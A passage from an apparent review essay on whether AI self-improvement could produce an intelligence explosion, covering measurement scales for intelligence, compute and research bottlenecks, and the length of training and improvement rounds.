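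The difference matters a great deal to Felten's forecast, because he assumed that the pace of improvement rises with the logarithm of intelligence. If it instead rises as intelligence to the power of 0.6, as chess strength does with computing power, the growth exponent is 0.6. Each doubling then takes about 1.3 times as long as the last, so there is still no explosion. If intelligence again rises by one unit a year when it stands at 2, it reaches 1,024 in about 56 years instead of 125, and a million after another 900 years or so instead of 57,000. Both versions use chess as a stand-in for AI research, although chess programs don't design their successors.

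### Two attempts at a unit

In chess, "twice as strong" can usefully mean that the stronger player wins two points for every one it loses. Researchers have begun to look for a similar measure for intelligence in general.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, proposes measuring an AI model's ability on a ratio scale in bits. The test asks the model to continue a sequence, such as the first letters of the chemical elements. Each sequence's difficulty, measured with a smaller reference model, has two parts: the information in the least demanding hint that lets the reference model continue correctly, and the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens it uses in doing so. Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the search needed to find the answer, and a model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Across twelve models and 51 sequences, success fell as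 difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79.

The fitted curves put GPT-5.6 Sol at about 160 bits and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, at about 87. With a different reference model, the scores are about 152 and 78, so the ratio changes little. We could reasonably call the first model nearly twice as able as the second, at least at continuing sequences. But the 73-bit gap also represents about 10²² times as much search. The gap would nearly double the pace of AI research if that pace were proportional to bits, but would double it more than seventy times if it were proportional to search. A ratio scale therefore gives "twice as able" a definite meaning, but we can't use it to work out how much faster a system with twice the score would improve AI, which was the second thing Thorstad asked for.

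In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) note that many units, including the metre, rest on consensus. They propose levels of difficulty based on the share of the world's population that could solve a problem. In the simplest version, one person in ten can solve a problem at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and so on. A language model estimates these shares from the results of narrower groups, such as schoolchildren who took international tests. The scale covers 18 kinds of ability and knowledge separately, and it would make claims of "human-level" performance easier to compare. It is less suited to measuring an intelligence explosion, because nobody alive could solve a problem at level 10, and human results could not show how much harder the next problem was.

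### Which infinities depend on the scale

The shape of growth depends heavily on the scale, but Ord shows that whether growth becomes infinite at a finite date depends on it much less. He calls two measures similar if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. Switching between similar measures can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't create or remove a date at which growth becomes infinite.

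The two fastest curves in the background section show the difference. The one without an end date has the values 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in years 0 to 4. Its base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is ordinary exponential growth. Taking logarithms again gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a straight line. The singular curve reaches 40 by year 1.9 and becomes infinite at year 2. Its logarithm is only 5.3 at year 1.9, but that logarithm and the logarithm of that logarithm also become infinite at year 2.

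Rescaling doesn't change the date of any improvement, just as it didn't with Naam's scores. So if a system passes every level of ability before some date, it does so whatever numbers we assign to the levels.

Rescaling can still change the growth exponent. If we square every score, an exponent of 2 becomes 1.5, and an exponent of 0.5 becomes 0.75. Neither exponent crosses 1, and raising the scores to a fixed power never turns a singular curve into a non-singular one. If we take logarithms of the scores instead, the equation no longer has this form, and asking whether p is above 1 makes no sense. Researchers who report an exponent therefore need to say what their A measures.

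Ord's result has limited practical use, since hardly anyone expects growth to become infinite. But the year in which an AI system first does a particular piece of research without help is also the same on every scale, so forecasting that year doesn't require a unit of intelligence.

The result also fails if one measure has an upper limit and the other doesn't. Ord compares the percentage of tasks a system gets right with its mean time between failures, which is how long it runs, on average, between mistakes. Suppose a system gets 90 per cent of tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month. Its score grows linearly and reaches 100 per cent after ten months. Its mean time between failures, counted in tasks, starts at 10 and reaches 20 after five months, 40 after seven and a half and 80 after eight and three quarters. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's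 series, and after ten months the figure is infinite, which means only that the system has stopped making mistakes.

Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates and that better coordinates would remove it, whereas the infinity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

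If errors fall exponentially, as Felten describes, they never reach zero, and the mean time between failures grows exponentially and indefinitely. Felten argues that the benefits still level off, because if a right answer is worth a fixed amount more than a wrong one, most of the gain arrives soon after AI overtakes people. He allows that better answers might also make other tasks easier, and this exception could be large. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a hundred-step task without error only 37 per cent of the time, but at 99.9 per cent per step it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A change of less than one percentage point can therefore determine whether a system can do long pieces of work unaided.

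Even so, a system could be perfectly reliable at a fixed set of tasks without having unlimited intelligence. Ord makes this point about time horizons, which could become infinite if a system stopped failing at the kinds of task in the test. He extends it to computing efficiency, the quantity that most of the economic models use, which could go to infinity while the system remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking. Much of AI's recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and unlimited efficiency might not help with work that has no clear way of grading the result.

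## Uneven abilities and bottlenecks

Most of the models so far describe AI ability with a single number. In practice, some abilities may improve much faster than others, and research needs experiments as well as ability. If AI speeds up only part of the work, the other necessary steps become bottlenecks that limit the speed of the whole.

### Many kinds of intelligence

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to call a machine "smarter than humans". Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly also expects a machine that does many jobs to do each one worse than a specialist, because engineers can't optimise everything at once. His list of possible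 minds includes one that can imagine a greater mind but can't make it, and one that can make a greater mind but get no further. Neither would start the series of ever better machines that Good described.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar case in philosophical terms. It calls the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale the "linear model". "Linear" here describes the ranking, not the speed of progress, so intelligence could rise exponentially and still fit the model. If the model is wrong, a silly mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and a high IQ score doesn't prove that it has broad abilities. Current AI systems are uneven. According to Chan and colleagues, they are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work, yet GPT-6 fails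 some debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days.

But an intelligence explosion requires only the abilities used in AI research, not a single scale of intelligence. A company can get those abilities by combining specialised systems. Kelly himself expects groups of artificial minds to outdo people in many dimensions. He also says that AI is not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. That claim is as hard to check as the one he rejects because, as he reports in the same essay, experts have no metric for intelligence.

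Kelly is more persuasive about research than about minds. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that progress is held back only by a lack of intelligence. Physicists a thousand times as intelligent would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles, and biologists would still have to wait for cells to grow. Simulations run faster than the processes they model only because they leave something out, and somebody has to check them against the real processes, which don't speed up. Kelly thinks inventing better minds will also take experiments and trial and error. However, most AI experiments run on computers, so they are more likely to be limited by computing power than by slow physical processes such as cell growth.

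### Chollet on the pace of science

The AI researcher François Chollet argued from the history of science in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He noted that the number of scientists doubled about every fifty years from 1500 to 1900, and then apparently grew tenfold every fifty years. Yet understanding seemed to advance at a steady pace. He thought that physics had progressed no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before.

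Chollet explained this with a simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random value and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 units of effort each, and choose whichever remaining discoveries add up to the most value. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher scores 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. He concluded that science gets exponentially harder, so exponentially growing effort produces only linear progress.

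His numbers show a gentler decline. If each researcher's score fell by the same factor, the third would have scored about 120 instead of 246. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, which is close to growth with the square root of total effort (801, 1,133 and 1,387). This happens because researchers start with the options that take the least effort per point. If they become willing to spend twice as much effort per point, they get twice the total value for four times the total effort. This holds for about the first seventeen researchers, after which the field begins to run out of options. Until then, difficulty is quadratic, as in Naam's N² problem, and a self-improving system that builds on earlier work would progress at a steady rate.

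Chollet's model of a self-improving AI ends in stagnation because he assumes that the value of each discovery falls by a constant factor. If each discovery is worth half as much as the last, their total value is at most twice that of the first. The system's research ability then approaches a ceiling, and its rate of progress falls towards zero. He allows that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained. New paradigms can also open up new discoveries, though he expects their value to fall in the same way. But the ceiling depends on the constant factor, which is an assumption of his simulation and not a result of it.

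In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017), Chollet argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. Children who grow up in the wild, for example, never fully acquire human language. He compared tuning the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. He expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, but thought no single AI system would be able to create a better one, any more than a single person can. He also thought people and their tools had long been improving one another at a roughly linear pace.

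### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He accepted that a mind needs some experience to learn a task, but argued that it may need three days of experience rather than three decades. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, took three days to surpass everything human players had learned. Go is an unusually favourable example, though, because games could be played at the speed of the computers and the rules determined who had won. The program had a complete environment to learn in, which much scientific research lacks.

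Chollet had also argued that if brains were so powerful, people with exceptional IQs would solve the world's major problems or take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains share nearly the same design, so differences between people are weak evidence about a mind that is 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster. The cleverest chimpanzees can't build rockets, but that was no reason to conclude that humans would never reach the Moon.

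Yudkowsky and Chollet disagreed most directly over Chollet's claim that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined speeding up AI researchers a thousandfold without letting them do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that AI progress might become 50 times faster, whereas giving today's researchers computers a thousand times as fast would speed it up by at most a factor of 5. If the first guess follows a power law, doubling the researchers' speed makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. At that rate, Yudkowsky's original series of doublings would take about six years instead of four. Both numbers are guesses, but they allow for a substantial bottleneck and still imply that progress would accelerate.

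Chollet wrote that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor in each period. Yudkowsky cited world economic output as an obvious counterexample, and he is right about the general claim. He argued that people had found ways around one shortage after another, or the economy would have "run out of wheat in 1200 CE". But steady exponential growth with ever more researchers is not evidence that doubling times shorten. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that recent scientific progress has looked linear, which he blamed on human bureaucracies. Neither had a unit for measuring scientific understanding, so their agreement rests on a shared impression.

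### Intel as a test case

Naam had already proposed Intel as a real-world test. The company uses tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors. The new processors run better design software, which helps to design the next ones. This feedback has helped to sustain Moore's law, but doubling times have stayed roughly constant.

Yudkowsky had used the same company, Intel, in *Sustained Strong Recursion* to argue that such a loop is not really closed. He compared it to someone who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. The investor's income rises once and then stays level, because none of the interest buys more bonds. He suggested testing whether a loop is closed by adding to what has accumulated and seeing whether growth speeds up. He guessed that computers from ten years ahead would hardly help Intel's engineers. But if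 the engineers were software running on Intel's chips, chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast, and a technical problem that would have held them up for ten years would hold them up for about eight weeks.

A commenter objected that engineers couldn't simulate modern chips on 1998 computers. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old computers together and still spend only a small part of its income on them. In the same discussion, Hanson pointed out that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without growth accelerating. Another weakness of the thought experiment is that it speeds up much besides the engineers. Yudkowsky also runs Intel's customers and investors on the faster chips and gives the engineers robots that keep up with them, which removes most of the bottlenecks that Chollet and Kelly had in mind.

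The estimate of about 5 for r, the return to research, in chips from 1971 to 2014 leaves out whatever help researchers got from better computers. If computers had made each researcher ten times as productive, effective effort would have risen 180-fold instead of eighteenfold, and r would be about 2.9. For r to be 1, computers would have had to make each researcher about 165,000 times as productive.

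The Intel case therefore shows that a feedback loop does not have to lead to an explosion. But it is poor evidence about what happens when the researchers themselves improve, because the people at Intel kept thinking at the same speed. AI research is now somewhere between these two cases, because AI systems write much of the code while people still make many of the important decisions.

### When one process lags behind

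*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, contains a simple mathematical model of a bottleneck. Suppose that an AI system depends on two processes, and that AI research improves only the second. If their efficiencies are A1 and A2, the computing costs of the processes are 1/A1 and 1/A2. Both processes are necessary, so the costs add up:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If both efficiencies start at 1, the two processes need 2 units of resources in total, and overall efficiency, A, is 0.5. A tenfold gain in A2 cuts the total to 1.1 units, which raises A by a factor of 1.8. Even an unlimited gain in A2 would only double A, because the first process would still need the same resources as before.

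Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of unevenness to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. In the example below, A1 stays at 1 and A2 starts at 0.1, so the second process initially accounts for nearly all of the cost. Better AI does more research, so the growth rate of A2 is proportional to A.

| A2 | Second process's share of total cost | Annual growth rate of A2 | Annual growth rate of A |
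|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 61% | 30% |
| 10 | 9% | 110% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 120% | 1% |

The growth rate of A triples at first, which could look like the start of an explosion. It then falls back to its initial value and keeps falling, even though the second process is improving faster than ever. This happens because a 1 per cent gain in A2 always raises A by 1 per cent multiplied by the second process's share of the cost, and that share shrinks as the process improves.

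A spurt can also end because a process is close to its limit. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip are 50 per cent efficient, they can become at most twice as efficient. Improvement elsewhere may continue for much longer, since some algorithms have become more efficient by several orders of magnitude.

Growth could pick up again if AI started to improve the lagging process. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where people can check results cheaply, such as in making a finished model cheaper to run. It may help less with designing new model architectures, which are expensive to test. In Tadepalli's model, the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI becomes more capable, which eases the bottleneck. How much this helps depends on how fast that share shrinks, and Chan and colleagues found no empirical data on which tasks will stay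 hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

### Narrow and broad abilities

The feedback loop requires only that AI systems be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate a narrow ability, which improves algorithms, from a broad ability, which produces value in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ability feeds back into research. If it is strong enough, algorithmic progress can accelerate even if growth in broad ability and economic output does not.

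This could happen if better algorithms alone were enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but other practical skills also needed data that nobody had. Chan and colleagues similarly write that an AI system can quickly test whether a change to its own training works, but progress in biology may depend on slow and expensive real-world measurements.

A machine might therefore outdo people at designing machines, as Good's argument requires, while remaining worse at much else. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could solve old mathematical puzzles and produce new materials through computational chemistry, while less tidy fields progress slowly. This is fairly close to Kelly's picture of many separate abilities, except that several would grow explosively.

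The separation might not last. A narrow system optimised for benchmarks could discover, for example, how to learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use, which would help with almost every task. But AI research may itself need abilities that are hard to test, such as the judgment to recognise a promising direction. If narrow systems never acquire them, they may produce many small optimisations but no major breakthroughs, and the loop could weaken even within AI research.

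### Computing power for experiments

In an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, the number of AI researchers grows but the stock of chips doesn't. The researchers might then spend most of their time waiting for computing power to run their experiments. This problem is separate from the limits on how many of them can usefully work in parallel.

How serious this would be depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If the price of researchers rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises costs uses σ per cent more computing power per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of computing power sets a maximum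 speed for research. In the standard formula, with equal weights,

pace of research = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, both starting at 1. The two-process example has the same form, with σ equal to 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the condition for an explosion in each case when computing power is fixed. If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as usual. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since a human team of fixed size could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

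They then estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies used more of it per employee. The size of this response gave a σ of 2.58, which means computing power and researchers are easy to substitute for each other.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a model in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Training runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing got cheaper. The estimate of σ in this model was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

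The data can't show which model is right. They cover only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the employee counts include people who don't do research. In one check, a different way of calculating computing prices lowered the first estimate to 0.89, just below the dividing line. The biggest problem is that Whitfill and Wu assumed every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level every year, so the second model can't show how companies respond when that number changes. A wrong ratio would do no harm if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, nine times as much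 as the final training runs.

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, replied to an earlier version of the objection, in which Epoch AI cited an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. He doubted that this estimate applies to AI research, because it comes from small changes in the number of workers and does not cover workers who become more intelligent or think faster. He also found it hard to believe that, as the estimate implies, trillions of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only five or six times as fast as now, even though they could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failures early. Davidson thought σ was most likely between 0.83 and 1. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same computing power, before allowing for ideas getting harder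 to find.

| σ | Source of the value | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Two-process example | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | US manufacturing | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | Low end of Davidson's range | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | Dividing line | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu's first estimate | 4.6 | 330 | about 32,000 | no limit |

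Davidson concluded that computing power is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. The table supports this for the first tenfold increase in labour, but by a thousandfold increase the two ends of his range differ by a factor of three. He put the chance of a software explosion, which he defined as a gain in under a year equivalent to using 100,000 times more computing power for training, at 10 to 40 per cent.

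His most important reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Eth and Davidson had observed that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. When both inputs grow at the same rate, neither becomes a bottleneck, and the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1, whatever the value of σ.

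This reply fails if useful experiments have to be close to the size of the largest training runs, because better algorithms don't change how many experiments of that size a fixed stock of chips can run. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, but progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. That is good evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against a value like 0.7, because the number of researchers grew a great deal over the same period and could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

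Ryan Greenblatt raised another objection to the low estimates in a comment on Davidson's post. Computing power for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-million-fold in thirteen years, and research labour perhaps a thousand- or ten-thousandfold. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a severe bottleneck, and that doesn't seem to have happened. Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple model, but less compelling if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments.

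There is some evidence that large experiments matter. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, gives large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small ones, so a small experiment could have undervalued it. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and they may get better at it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed.

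Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to get better data. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but AI systems could stand in for some of the human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. If doubling either one alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, the two are complements, and a growing population of AI researchers would soon be short of computing power.

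## How long one round of improvement takes

An AI system can't help build its successor until it is working, and getting it to work takes time. The growth equation from the background section leaves out this delay, because it feeds every gain back into research immediately. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord adds the delay. He uses the term "generation time" for the length of one full round of improvement, from a working AI system to the better successor it helps build. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

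Ord gives the example of a microphone that howls because it picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps, each lasting that long. People often can't hear such short steps, and an equation that treats the growth as continuous works well enough. A round of AI improvement can last months or years, in which case the steps affect the result.

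### Doubling time and generation time

Doubling time depends on both how long a round takes and how much it achieves:

average doubling time = generation time / number of doublings in the round

A one-second round that doubles a system's ability and a two-second round that quadruples it have the same doubling time, one second. Doubling time is therefore a convenient summary, but it doesn't show how long a round takes.

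Suppose a system squares its ability every six months, starting from 2.

| Round | Ability at the start | Ability at the end | Doublings in the round | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 months |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 3 months |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | 4 | 1.5 months |
| 4 | 256 | 65,536 | 8 | 0.75 months |

Ability never becomes infinite, even though the average doubling time halves from each round to the next, which resembles Yudkowsky's series. The first round has one doubling of six months, the second has two of three months, the third has four of one and a half months, and the fourth has eight of three quarters of a month. Every round takes six months, so the total time grows without limit. After five years, ability is a number with 309 digits and doubles in less than nine hours on average.

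In Yudkowsky's series, every round contains exactly one doubling, so the rounds shrink from two years to one year and then to six months. Because the doubling time always equals the length of a round, it is easy to miss that the infinity comes from the shrinking rounds.

If each round of improvement takes a fixed amount of time, ability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however strong the feedback is. With a growth exponent of 2, a starting ability of 1 and k set to 1, ability in the continuous equation becomes infinite after one unit of time. If each gain instead takes effect only at the end of a round lasting one unit, ability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability remains finite after any number of rounds. Fixed rounds produce this kind of growth whenever the gain per round rises more than proportionally with ability,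 while continuous equations produce it only in a narrow range of cases.

### When infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time

Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and Aₙ the system's ability at the end of it. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... is finite, and Aₙ grows without bound

If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is finite at that date. If ability has an upper bound, even infinitely many rounds can't take it past that bound. Growth is therefore singular only if the lengths add up to a finite total and ability grows without bound. Conversely, if both conditions hold, every round ends by the date reached by adding that total to the start date, and ability passes every finite level before then.

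Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps in a finite time. The rounds have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to be finite. If the nth round lasts 1/2ⁿ years, the rounds take a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and all of them fit into one year. If it lasts 1/n years instead, the first ten rounds take 2.9 years, the first thousand take 7.5 and the first million take 14.4. This total grows without limit, because a third plus a quarter is more than a half, and so is the sum of the next four fractions, the next eight, and so on.

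However large the gain per round, ability can't become infinite in a finite time if the rounds shrink too slowly. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In one, the nth round lasts 1/n years and multiplies ability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within 25 months, but it never becomes infinite. In the other, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to ability. Ability becomes infinite after about a hundred years, but has reached only about 70 by year fifty. Growth that becomes infinite by a finite date can therefore be much slower, over any period that people would care about, than growth that never does.

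### Moravec's condition

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the weakest feedback that would still produce an infinity. Moravec let the world's knowledge, W, grow at a rate equal to total computing power, V, plus a constant contribution from people:

dW/dt = V + 1

Moravec at first assumed that computing power rises exponentially with knowledge, because each discovery multiplies the benefits of the others. A better sorting algorithm, for example, is worth more on a faster chip. Under this assumption knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time, but Moravec thought it too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. If computing power instead equals knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If computing power equals the square of knowledge, as it might if both the power of each computer and the number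 of computers rose in proportion to knowledge, then knowledge W follows W = tan t. This becomes infinite after 1.57 units of time, where one unit is how long people alone would need to add one unit of knowledge.

Moravec had expected such mild assumptions to produce tame growth. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he later derived the rule given in the background section, that any growth exponent above 1 produces an infinity.

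Ord restates the result in terms of generations of machines. If each generation takes the same amount of work to design, the length of a round is inversely proportional to the speed of the machines doing the work. The table shows how long each round takes if the first takes two years.

| Speed of successive generations | Length of successive rounds, in years | Total for all rounds |
|---|---|---|
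| 1, 2, 3, 4, ... (linear) | 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5, ... | no limit |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, ... (quadratic) | 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.125, ... | 3.3 years |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, ... (exponential) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, ... | 4 years |

Quadratic growth in speed reaches infinity sooner than Yudkowsky's doublings, because the squares stay ahead of the powers of two until the seventh generation, and most of the total time has passed by then. The improvements can also become quite small, since the hundredth generation has to be only 2 per cent faster than the ninety-ninth. So the argument doesn't need every generation to double in speed, but it does need each one to take no more work than the last, and there must be no minimum time that a round can take.

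### Loops that take seconds, months and decades

AI can contribute to several feedback loops at once, and Ord says one round can take anywhere from seconds to decades. In the shortest loop, AI changes the software around a model, often called a scaffold or harness, which gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. An AI system can write a new version in seconds, but testing whether it is better usually takes longer, because the system has to attempt enough tasks to reveal a difference. Faster chips or shorter tests would reduce this time.

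But a quick loop may have little room for improvement. Ord thinks an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold might make some gains, but that these would soon run out if the model inside stayed the same. A better scaffold also doesn't necessarily make the system better at designing scaffolds. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model and its harness from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. It notes that a system can keep producing better agents even if its improver never changes.

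Pretraining, which means training a new model from scratch, takes months. More efficient algorithms can shorten a run by reducing the computation it needs, and more chips can share the work. But some calculations still have to wait for earlier ones, which Trammell gave as a reason to expect limits on parallel research.

The loop through chip manufacturing takes the longest. Ord gives the example of a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips. Designing that successor could take decades. AI could speed up the design and replace some prototypes with simulations, and robots might build factories faster, but engineers would still have to make the equipment and get it to work reliably. Designing new chips for existing factories avoids part of this delay.

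The quick loops involve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they can't set the overall pace for long. Once their easy gains run out, further progress has to wait for a new model or new chips.

### Training runs and release cycles

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that a leading company's training run lasted about three months and that its frontier models were one to two years apart. The gap between models was longer because researchers also needed time to find improvements worth training into a new one.

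Epoch AI analysed 38 large language models and found that training time at the frontier had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expected this growth to stop by around 2027, because a run of more than about nine months would achieve less than a shorter run that started later and used better chips and algorithms throughout. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate of g a year, a run of L years that must end on a fixed date achieves an amount of training proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and hardware 1.35 times. This makes g equal to ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the longest worthwhile run 8.6 months.

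The same formula suggests that faster progress would shorten training runs even if nobody tried to shorten them. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the longest worthwhile run would last about six weeks.

The evidence for 2026 is less direct. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) reports that outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs last three to four months. From the labels on an OpenAI chart, gw infers that two of the company's base models (models that have been pretrained but not trained further) were five to six months apart that year. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe the chart as covering 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, which came out in 2022. That is an average of one every three or four months.

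But this average isn't the generation time, because a company can work on several models at once. Suppose a model takes a year to build and a company starts a new one every four months. The company will release three models a year, but each will benefit only from models that existed during its development. Releases may therefore be frequent even when each round is long. Ord suggests that policymakers could require leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

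### Would retraining stop the acceleration?

Forethought argues that rounds of improvement can get shorter even if training each new model takes three months at first, because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to train faster. When training becomes twice as efficient, the company can either train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time.

Forethought's central estimate is that, once AI does all the research, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.2. To halve the length of a round, the company must also halve its training time, and that requires a sixth doubling of efficiency. The exponent then falls to about 1.17, and the series of doublings takes about 20 per cent longer. In a more extreme case, where one doubling of efficiency would otherwise double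 the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two doublings and the series takes about 70 per cent longer.

The delay is much longer if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought modelled this with algorithms whose efficiency initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table gives the number of months until the model goes to infinity.

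| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With 100-day runs, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely from that starting point, unless AI systems improve a lot without retraining, for example through better scaffolds or more efficient operation. It calls the analysis a rough research note and has limited confidence in the results.

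All these figures assume that training time can keep falling towards zero. If it has a minimum, Ord's theorem rules out infinite progress in a finite time. Progress could still accelerate for many rounds before the minimum mattered, so Forethought can be right that retraining won't prevent an explosion, even if its model eventually fails.

Companies can also lengthen the rounds on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a November 2026 essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports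 that Anthropic is also introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones.

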